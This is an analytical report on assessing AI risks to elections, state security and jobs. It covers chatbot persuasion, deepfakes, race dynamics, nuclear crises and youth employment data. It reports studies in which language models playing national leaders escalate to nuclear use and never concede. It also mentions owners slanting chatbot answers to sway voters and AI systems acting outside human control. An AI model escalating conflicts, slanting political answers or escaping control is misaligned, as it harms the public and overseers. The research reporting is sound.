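The same multiplication shows what would have to change. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Shift among those reached | Voters reached | Effect left on polling day | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 points | 2% | One third | 0.07 points |
| Conversations ten months before the vote | 10 points | 2% | One seventh | 0.03 points |
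| Conversations in the last two days | 10 points | 2% | Nearly all | 0.2 points |
| Slanted answers from a popular chatbot | 2 points | 40% | All, because people keep using it | 0.8 points |

A very small shift can change the result of a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, so 269 Bush voters switching to Al Gore would have reversed the result. A shift of 0.07 points in Florida would have been about 4,000 voters. But campaigns rarely know in advance which state will be that close, so they would have to pay for the same effort in many others.

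Getting a message to voters is no longer an obstacle when they consult chatbots themselves. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey by a foundation of American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source, but people can absorb a claim without thinking about where they read it. Organisations on the American left and right now study how AI models describe candidates and how to change those descriptions. El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026) reports concern that rival states will also manipulate chatbots to make disinformation look more legitimate.

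The largest effects could come from whoever controls a widely used model. If two parties both send out persuasive chatbots, much of the effect cancels out, but this doesn't happen when the model's owner decides which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the owner would keep this power even if every campaign had equal access. The 2-point slant in the table is illustrative, since none of the studies here measured slant in a popular chatbot during an election. An assessor could look for slant by asking the main chatbots the same questions about each party every week and recording any sudden change in their answers.

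### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Many countries voted in 2024, and there was less deceptive AI content than predicted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 cases of political AI content from that year. According to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025), 39 involved no intention to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to read out what he typed. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. This suggests that AI makes little difference to producing a single fake, but it is weaker evidence about producing many. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million without AI, and AI removes most of that cost.

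Foreign governments also tried to influence the 2024 elections. NPR's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) quotes Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who described some fake videos and statements that misused the FBI's insignia as "high volume and low impact" and said that mostly Russia's own bots had seen them. The most disruptive acts on election day were hoax bomb threats to polling places, which anyone can email without AI.

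The most serious case was in Romania. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with little support in earlier polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents then described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used a large network of accounts and paid influencers. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The documents did not establish how many votes the campaign had moved, and such a network does not need generative AI. But regardless of the number of votes, this was a strategic harm on the test of damage to a function of the state, because Romania lost an election result and many of its citizens believed that either the Russians or the judges had stolen it.

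The American midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated advertising heavily. Spending on it rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, citing the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, as Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports. Some advertisements were absurd, such as one that put a Democratic candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse. Others are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a realistic deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading aloud old social media posts that he had actually written.

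The Democrats won by a landslide, and Talarico and the candidate in the Trojan horse were both elected. The advertisements did not prevent the Republicans' defeat, but they may still have had an effect. The polls had already predicted a Democratic victory, and because polls are commonly wrong by two or three points, an effect of half a point could not be detected from the result.

The list of advertisements is probably biased as well. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), the Wesleyan researchers explain that they relied on news coverage and on students trained to spot AI, because many of the advertisements did not disclose it. This method misses convincing AI advertisements, so the finding that AI advertisements looked ridiculous is partly a result of the method. A Republican strategist told Connecticut Public that by 2028 viewers would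 be unable to recognize AI advertisements.

Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience, with some exceptions. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes one operation by a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516. A month-old account on X posted two videos, probably made with AI, that made false accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts pushed those posts at politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. X suspended two of the accounts by the end of the following day. AI probably made the videos cheaper to produce, but they reached a large audience only after the popular accounts joined in. The view count doesn't show how many voters saw the video,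 because some views come from bots, people abroad or repeat viewings.

Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races. It judged that roughly one post in nine showed signs of coordinated or fake activity. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which relays a New York Times report. If fake posts were as common on X as in the whole sample, each got on average about a sixtieth as many views as a real one. People ran some of the suspect accounts, and Cyabra did not establish where the networks came from.

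CNA reports that American intelligence agencies judged after the vote that foreign efforts had been minimal overall, and that there was no sign anyone had hacked voting systems. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that some attempts may come to light later, because people targeted by foreign agents have reasons to keep quiet.

### Loss of trust in evidence

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd waiting for his opponent, Kamala Harris, in Detroit had been produced by AI. Legal scholars call the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". It grows as fakes become more common, because real evidence becomes easier to deny.

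This can happen even if no fake deceives anyone. Suppose 100 shocking recordings of politicians circulate in a year and 95 of them are genuine. AI then adds 280 fakes. Now only 95 of the 380 recordings, or one in four, are genuine. A voter who can't tell them apart would be right to doubt every one, so a politician filmed taking a bribe is more likely to survive the scandal.

Fakes can also undermine true stories. After immigration agents shot Alex Pretti dead in Minneapolis, an AI-generated image showed him on his knees with a pistol to his head. Mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress circulated it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the evidence about the killing could then point to a proven fake.

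The communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the bigger threat is the slow erosion of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. He may be right, but trust is hard to measure and changes for many reasons, including recessions, scandals and wars. A survey that only asks whether people trust the news cannot separate the effect of AI from these other causes. It would be better to show people a mix of genuine and fake recordings every year and track the share who reject the genuine ones. If that share rises while people get no better at spotting fakes, trust has been damaged.

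### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Surveys have found widespread concern about AI and false information, but this concern is not evidence of harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In another survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

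Sceptics argue that the effect of false stories is limited by how many people want them and how many see them, and that making them easier to produce changes neither. The internet already holds far more false stories than anybody reads, and people can find ones that suit their views without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that successful misinformation mostly appeals to people who already agree with it, so it reinforces loyalties more than it wins converts. In the preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to go on consuming little political news and durable, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve.

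The midterms fit this argument well. Spending on AI advertisements rose more than 3,000-fold and fake accounts produced a large share of the posts, but this had little visible effect.

A common objection is that votes are the wrong measure, because a campaign can also affect trust and which subjects people discuss. For example, a false story about a candidate might change no votes directly but take up four of the last ten days of news coverage, which the candidate spends denying it instead of talking about hospitals. An experiment that asks whether people believed the story would miss this effect. Researchers can measure it by comparing how much coverage each subject gets before and after a fake appears, although they would still have to show that journalists would otherwise have covered something else.

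A weakness of this reply is that a harm that never shows up in votes is easy to assert and hard to disprove. As with other slow harms, the claim needs a measurable sign, perhaps that people more often reject genuine recordings as fake.

Chatbots present a stronger objection to the sceptics, whose argument works for articles and videos that compete for attention. A chatbot that people already consult has both demand and reach. Nyhan and colleagues partly accept this. They expect AI to have its greatest political effects where it helps groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and where a state that controls AI development builds its preferred narratives into the technology. An assessor can therefore reasonably give a low estimate for the effect of mass-produced fakes, on present evidence, but a much less certain estimate for the effect of slanted models.

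### Why official bodies disagree

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies omitted foreign threats to elections from their annual threat assessment for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). In a separate report, Defense One (2026) also found no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference or disinformation, although the subject had drawn much comment at the equivalent hearing in 2024. The EU, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks in its Code of Practice, and in November 2025 the European Commission presented a "European Democracy Shield" against foreign interference and disinformation.

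New evidence does not explain the American change. Lebanon 24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل معركة الانتخابات الأميركية.. روسيا في دائرة الاتهام* summarizes a New York Times report on classified American assessments, which concluded that the Kremlin had approved a digital campaign to inflame divisions and weaken confidence in the vote. When a senator asked Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, whether there was no foreign threat to the midterms, she answered that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed one.

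Politics explains more of it. El Financiero reports that the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a similar centre under Gabbard's office on the grounds that they restricted free speech. Trump has also repeatedly rejected the intelligence agencies' findings that Russia tried to help him in 2016. Romania gave European governments a concrete example of the danger, and EU law already requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections. European officials have political interests too, since it is more comfortable for them to attribute a populist's success to a foreign plot than to voters' anger.

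The two sides also address different problems. The American document covers threats to the United States, including those from foreign adversaries, while the European measures are meant to protect the electoral process from harm by anyone, including a platform whose recommendations favour one candidate by accident. A government could want that protection even if it accepted that AI has changed few votes so far.

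An assessor should therefore treat the American document's omission as missing information, not as a low estimate. Other sources are also limited. CNA reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units after the US government scaled back its own teams in 2025, and that researchers depend on social media companies for data. Much of the evidence about the next election will come from the companies whose products the campaigns use.

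## Assessing risks that arise between states

Hackers and propagandists adapt to defences, but a rival government can react to almost everything another government does, including its precautions. Suppose country A adds an AI system to its air defences that can fire without an officer's approval. A's engineers can test whether the system works, but not whether it makes A safer, because that depends on how country B responds. B might accept the change, copy it, or plan to strike earlier in the next crisis.

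The analyst therefore has to model choices as well as capabilities, by listing each government's options, estimating what it would gain or lose from each, and working out which it would choose given what it expects the other side to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws a related distinction between "tame" technical problems, such as adding location tracking to AI chips, and "wicked" ones, such as enforcing export controls. Engineers can keep testing a tracker until it works. Export controls give smugglers a reason to find new routes and foreign firms a reason to make their own chips, so past success is a poor guide to how well the controls will work in the future.

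Governments' beliefs about AI also affect the risk of conflict, even when those beliefs are false. A government that wrongly believes its rival is months away from a decisive weapon may attack just as readily as one that is right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with at least human ability across most mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), who was then directing work on global risks at the American research organisation RAND, told US senators that perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself.

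### Racing that cuts safety margins

Suppose two states each have a powerful AI system almost ready, and each can either test it for a year or deploy it now. Leading is worth 60 points, and if both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading. Each system deployed untested has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that takes 100 points from both states. These invented figures give the following average scores.

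| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 30, B 30 | A −10, B 50 |
| A rushes | A 50, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A scores 20 points more by rushing. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 10 points each instead of 30. Rushing gains a state 30 points but adds 10 to its own expected losses and 10 to its rival's. The rival's losses don't affect its choice. On these figures, both states will rush as long as the chance of disaster is below 30%.

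In the example, better measurement of the danger could also slow the race, because leaders who believe the chance of disaster is 10% when it is really 40% will rush by mistake. Exaggerating the prize speeds it up. If leaders think the lead is worth 100 points, they will accept a chance of disaster of up to 50%.

Some officials openly favour speed. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy on the principle that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues instead that giving up regulation to win the race would worsen the threats to national security, for example if AI systems failed while controlling military operations. The disagreement is largely about how much worse such a failure would be than coming second in the race, and nobody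 has measured the harm from either.

Real governments can also talk to each other, unlike the states in the table. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. This was relatively easy to agree on because both governments fear such groups and neither has to slow down. A joint promise to test for a year would be much harder to agree on, since each side would need a way to check that the other was running the tests.

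### Crises that AI speeds up or distorts

In a nuclear crisis, sensors pick up a signal, software classifies it, staff summarise the situation and draft options, and a leader chooses one. AI can affect every step before the leader's choice. It can shorten the time available to check a warning, because a rival using AI can plan and strike faster. It can also distort the choice, for instance by misreading a radar track or leaving a peaceful option out of a summary.

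*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These pledges cover the final decision, but a leader could keep full control of that decision and still base it on a wrong summary.

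False warnings have happened without AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on the political situation as well as the machine. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only a 1% chance of being genuine. If the daily chance rises to one in 1,000 in a severe crisis, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being genuine. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, because officers then have the most reason to believe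 it.

If better AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm in the crisis was false would fall from about 9% to 1%. But a government might respond by removing the officer who checks alarms, and then nobody could stop the false ones that remained. A government might also accept that danger to strengthen its threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible precisely because they reduce human control.

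### Language models as national leaders

No nuclear crisis has yet tested AI advisers, so researchers have had language models play the leaders themselves. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight invented countries. In each game, one model ran all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers ran 150 games, ten for each of five models in each of three opening situations.

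Every model increased its countries' military strength in every situation, although it could have disarmed them. In games that began without a conflict, nuclear actions made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's choices, none of GPT-4's, and 7.1% of those made by GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training. All five models are now obsolete, but the GPT-4-Base result still matters because people can remove the safety training from models they download.

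Payne, of King's College London, used more recent models to simulate a crisis between two invented nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and themselves. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 games (95%), and 16 games (76%) escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns.

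The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the game's random accidents escalated a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2.

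The design probably made the models more aggressive. Each game had a winner, and according to some of the instructions, the leader might not get another opportunity. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other events in the scenario.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner test of deadlines, with 320 games played by four models.

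| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 65% |
| More countries | 81% |
| Players can communicate | 42.5% |
| Players know the game will last exactly ten periods | 100% |

A player who knows when the game will end has less reason to hold back, because there is no later punishment to fear. Analysts can look for similar conditions in real disputes, such as an ultimatum or a belief that a rival will soon be too strong to challenge. The lower rate when players could communicate is some evidence for keeping channels open between governments, although the players were machines.

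Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to make single decisions rather than play whole games. The models gave about 380,000 answers across 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and to use them in under 2%.

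Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95% arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, each containing many decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, with two leaders deciding on each turn. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The pressure to win and the differences between the models could account for the rest of the gap. An assessor who reads that a model "almost never" recommends a nuclear strike should therefore ask how many times an official would consult it during a crisis.

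The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This difference could come from prejudice in the training data or from a reasonable reading of each country's real policy, and the study's results cannot separate the two explanations.

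### What human players add

To find out whether models behave like people, researchers have to give both the same wargame. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

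In the first round, the models were more likely than humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets. A more serious flaw is that the players' personalities made no significant difference. A team of pacifists behaved much like a team of "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated teams hardly argued. Anyone trying to predict a real government's behaviour needs to know how its leader differs from others, and these simulations did not capture such differences.

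Wargames with human players also have limits. The players know that nobody will die, and experts are too expensive to gather for thousands of games. In the Taiwan game, the players leaned towards an American perspective, and the organisers scripted China's response. The game can therefore show how American officials might react to China, but not how Chinese officials would respond.

Even small exercises can identify what a government would need to know in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times at RAND, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system outside anyone's control. Four runs are too few to estimate the probability of war, but they suggest that a state unable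 to identify its attacker quickly might retaliate against the wrong country.

| Source | Useful for | Weak for |
|---|---|---|
| Models playing leaders | How a particular model responds to deadlines, wording and rivals | What a real leader would do |
| Experts playing leaders | Which facts and options officials would ask for | How often a crisis would end in war |
| Past crises | How leaders behaved when the danger was real | Crises in which both sides use AI |

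These simulations leave out the most likely case, an official who takes advice from a model. Rivera and colleagues warn that such officials could come to approve the model's proposals with little thought, which would leave it in charge in practice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) adds that if a government took all its advice from one company's model, that advice would reflect a single geopolitical outlook, and proposes using several models as a check. This might help, but only if officials reconsider when the models disagree, rather than pick the answer they like.

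### Dependence on foreign or private suppliers

Dependence becomes a strategic risk in stages. A ministry comes to rely on a supplier's model or chips for an important task, and its staff stop maintaining an alternative. The supplier, the supplier's government or an enemy then cuts off access or threatens to. The ministry must either stop performing the task or concede, and the threat alone may be enough to change its policy.

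The Pentagon had such a dispute with Anthropic, an American company that was the first AI developer to put its leading models on classified US government networks. Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Cipher Brief. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

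The Pentagon's complaint has some merit, since a private company was limiting what a government could do with a tool it relied on. But the designation gave other AI companies a reason to avoid defence work and risked depriving the armed forces of a leading model. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies called such treatment of American AI companies "a strategic gift to Beijing". The most useful figure for an assessor is how long a replacement would take. If a ministry needs nine months to approve another model for secret work and its supplier can leave with one month's notice, the ministry could be without the service for eight months.

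The supplier may also be willing but unable to deliver. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. Those centres served customers on different sides of international politics, so a country could lose its computing services because of a war it isn't fighting. Losing the connection to a data centre can have the same effect. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so troops would lose access if an enemy jammed their communications.

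Many governments hope to avoid such problems through strategic autonomy, the freedom to act without relying on others. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI will prevent them from achieving it. They map the layers of capability that a country needs to turn AI into national power. No emerging power has all the chips, computing capacity, capital, talent and energy needed to develop leading models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. The gap between emerging powers and the great powers may therefore grow. The great powers will not achieve dominance either, because they still depend on others for resources and markets.

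Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, is more hopeful about smaller countries, suggesting that heavy spending on military AI may give them a chance to catch up and develop specialities. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a country can build excellent drone software without being able to train a leading general-purpose model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to keep enough capacity of their own, without trying to match the United States and China in every area or cutting useful ties. For example, a country might keep an older, weaker model on its own computers for emergencies, because nobody abroad could switch it off.

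### The American threat assessment and the speed of adoption

US intelligence agencies treated AI and quantum computing as central drivers of power and strategic risk in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, The Cipher Brief reports. They judged China the most capable competitor in AI and concluded that it aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. They also warned that AI had already influenced the choice of targets in recent conflicts.

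The Cipher Brief argues that the focus on who leads in models is misplaced. The estimates it cites put China's freely available models three to seven months behind the best American ones, though China may have better models that it hasn't released. Armed forces, however, take years to absorb a new technology. If the United States had a model seven months before China but took 36 months to bring it into service, and China took 24, China's forces would have theirs in month 31, five months before the Americans. Mitre draws a similar lesson from military history, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

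This argument is strongest for equipment and command systems. Before troops can rely on AI, a military needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who is responsible, and connections to systems that are often decades old. A tool for breaking into networks needs much less of this and might be usable within days, so a seven-month lead could be decisive in cyber operations. American forces can also move quickly in some areas. Tech Policy Press describes the Iran war as the first in which the US military used leading AI systems on such a scale.

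The evidence on adoption is also thin. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University figures that rank the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. But these figures measure adoption in the civilian economy. An assessor would do better to estimate the lead and the adoption time separately for each military use, such as cyberattack, drones and intelligence analysis.

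### RAND's five problems and a crash programme

Mitre's testimony sets out five problems that AGI would create for national security, drawn from a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The table adds the likely effects of a national crash programme to build AGI first, similar to the Manhattan Project.

| Problem | What could happen | Likely effect of a crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that prevents retaliation | Less chance that the rival gets it first |
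| Systemic shifts | AI changes what makes a country powerful, and some states adapt faster | Depends on whether the armed forces can use the result |
| Empowered nonexperts | People without training get help to make dangerous weapons | Worse if the technology leaks |
| Artificial entities | AI systems act outside human control | Worse if haste cuts testing |
| Instability | The race itself causes arms build-ups or a pre-emptive attack | Worse if rivals feel threatened |

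Mitre told RAND that such a programme makes perfect sense for a government concerned only with staying ahead, but that it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. A moratorium would reduce the danger of AI escaping control, but another country could use the pause to move ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. Mitre advises against concentrating too much on any one of the five.

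An analyst can follow that advice by scoring a policy twice, before and after the rival reacts. The percentages below are invented, and the totals assume that the three outcomes are equally bad and cannot happen together.

| Case | Rival gets a decisive weapon first | Race leads to war | State loses control of its own AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Programme, rival does not react | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
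| Programme, rival starts its own | 8% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

If the rival does not change its behaviour, the programme cuts the total risk from 13% to 8%. If the rival responds with its own programme, the risk rises to 17%. The programme does more harm than good if the chance of that response is above about 56%, so the analyst's estimate of a foreign government's reaction matters more than any single figure about the technology. Preventing a response by keeping the programme secret would be hard, because the programme needs enormous data centres and power stations, and a rival that discovered it would have good reason to assume the worst.

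## Assessing slow changes in jobs, power and human judgement

Chronic risks build up over years, so an assessor who waits for an event will miss them. A rival's decision to start a crash programme has a date, even if other governments learn of it late, but nobody will be able to name the day when officials could no longer judge a case without a machine, or when first jobs became too hard to get. An assessor can instead choose something measurable that should change if the risk is growing, and decide in advance how much change would matter.

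### Four decisions, with a benefits office as the example

Suppose a country's benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI system that recommends a decision on every claim. The caseworkers could gradually lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

The assessor needs an indicator, a measurement that tracks the risk. The share of recommendations that caseworkers reject is easy to collect but ambiguous, because it falls both when caseworkers stop thinking and when the system improves. A better indicator would be the number of known errors caseworkers catch when, twice a year, they decide some old claims without the AI.

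The baseline is the value to compare later results with. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of the errors before the agency introduces the system. If the agency runs its first test two years later, when that share has already fallen to 70%, it will mistake 70% for the normal level.

The threshold is the amount of change that would make the risk strategic, and it should depend on how much the state can cope with. If the appeal tribunals could correct the extra mistakes only while caseworkers caught at least 60% of errors, the threshold is 60%.

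The assessor also has to separate AI's effects from those of other causes. The agency could install the system in half its offices a year before the rest. If scores fall from 80% to 65% in the offices with AI and from 80% to 75% in the others, something else, such as experienced staff leaving, probably accounts for five points and AI for the other ten. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if scores in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

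There is some evidence that such losses happen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group of centres without the tool, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. The tool was also not generative AI.

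### The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism to plant pests. The Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office judged that the usual probability-based methods work less well for lasting risks that affect many systems at once. They instead gathered evidence on each risk, used scenarios and workshops to imagine how it might develop, and mapped which risks could make others worse. A typical entry gives the current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and remedies, the likely short-term direction and the main longer-term uncertainties.

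The AI entry warns that automating mental work could disrupt many industries and reduce income tax revenue, although businesses might use AI more to support staff than to replace them. It treats the number of lost and new jobs as uncertain, and notes that AI could open some jobs to more people by lowering the skill required. It also links risks that a ministry might assess separately. For example, AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government, especially among people who have lost their jobs.

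The entry calls it "crucial" to monitor AI's influence on employment, but it doesn't name a figure to monitor, a baseline or a level that would require action. It instead highlights that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which measures what goes into AI and is weak evidence about harm.

The omission is partly deliberate, since the analysis is meant to help organisations prepare for several futures. It advises them to pick a few risks, perhaps at random, write a short scenario that combines them, and follow the consequences for up to 20 years and beyond. This is a good way to find unexpected connections. But the government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, and without recorded baselines its readers will struggle to tell whether a risk has grown. An assessor could keep the map of connections and add two or three indicators to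 each entry.

### When job losses would become strategic

One possible threshold for job losses is based on their effect on public finances. Suppose a country where the average worker pays £10,000 a year in tax and each unemployed person costs £8,000 a year in benefits. Losing 500,000 jobs would cost the state £9 billion a year. If that is the most the treasury can absorb without cutting essential services, the threshold is around 500,000 jobs.

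AI's measured effect on total employment is still small. According to CBS News (2026), Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI has added 0.1 percentage points to the American unemployment rate, which stood at 4.3%. That is about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

Total unemployment is a late indicator because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. People looking for a first job would be affected first, so economists have focused on workers in their early twenties.

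### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from ADP, a company that pays the staff of many American firms. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

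The baseline matters because nearly half of the difference comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. Employment among workers aged 35–49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so the decline is mainly among young workers.

Three findings point towards AI. The gap, which was 15% a year earlier, was still widening in 2026. Firms had mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly have the chatbot Claude do tasks for them, rather than help them do the tasks themselves.

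Other findings weaken the case. Some differences between the groups began before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the gap to nine points. Also adjusting for remote work and exposure to interest rates reduces it to eight, which is no longer statistically significant. But the 95% range runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of three, so this result is consistent with both no effect of AI and the full original gap.

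The adjustment for education is also hard to interpret. Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjustment is right. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so education may be why AI affects some jobs more than others. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

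### No spike in graduate unemployment

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly government survey to measure unemployment among Americans aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment rate is normally almost two points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because new graduates are entering the job market, so the fair comparison is with earlier summers. The rate did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them added nearly two points to the rate but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

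This finding and the 19% gap can both be right. Suppose that out of 100 graduates, 60 used to find work in exposed occupations, 34 found other work and six were unemployed. Now 50 find work in exposed occupations, 44 find other work and six are unemployed. Employment in exposed occupations has fallen by a sixth, but the unemployment rate hasn't changed. Some of the ten extra graduates in other work may be in jobs that don't use their degrees, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

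Looking for a spike is also a better way to detect a sudden shock than a chronic risk. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four previous years. If AI has been reducing junior hiring a little each year since 2023, their baseline already includes part of that reduction. Their result is good evidence against a sudden crisis among new graduates in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline.

### What remote work may explain

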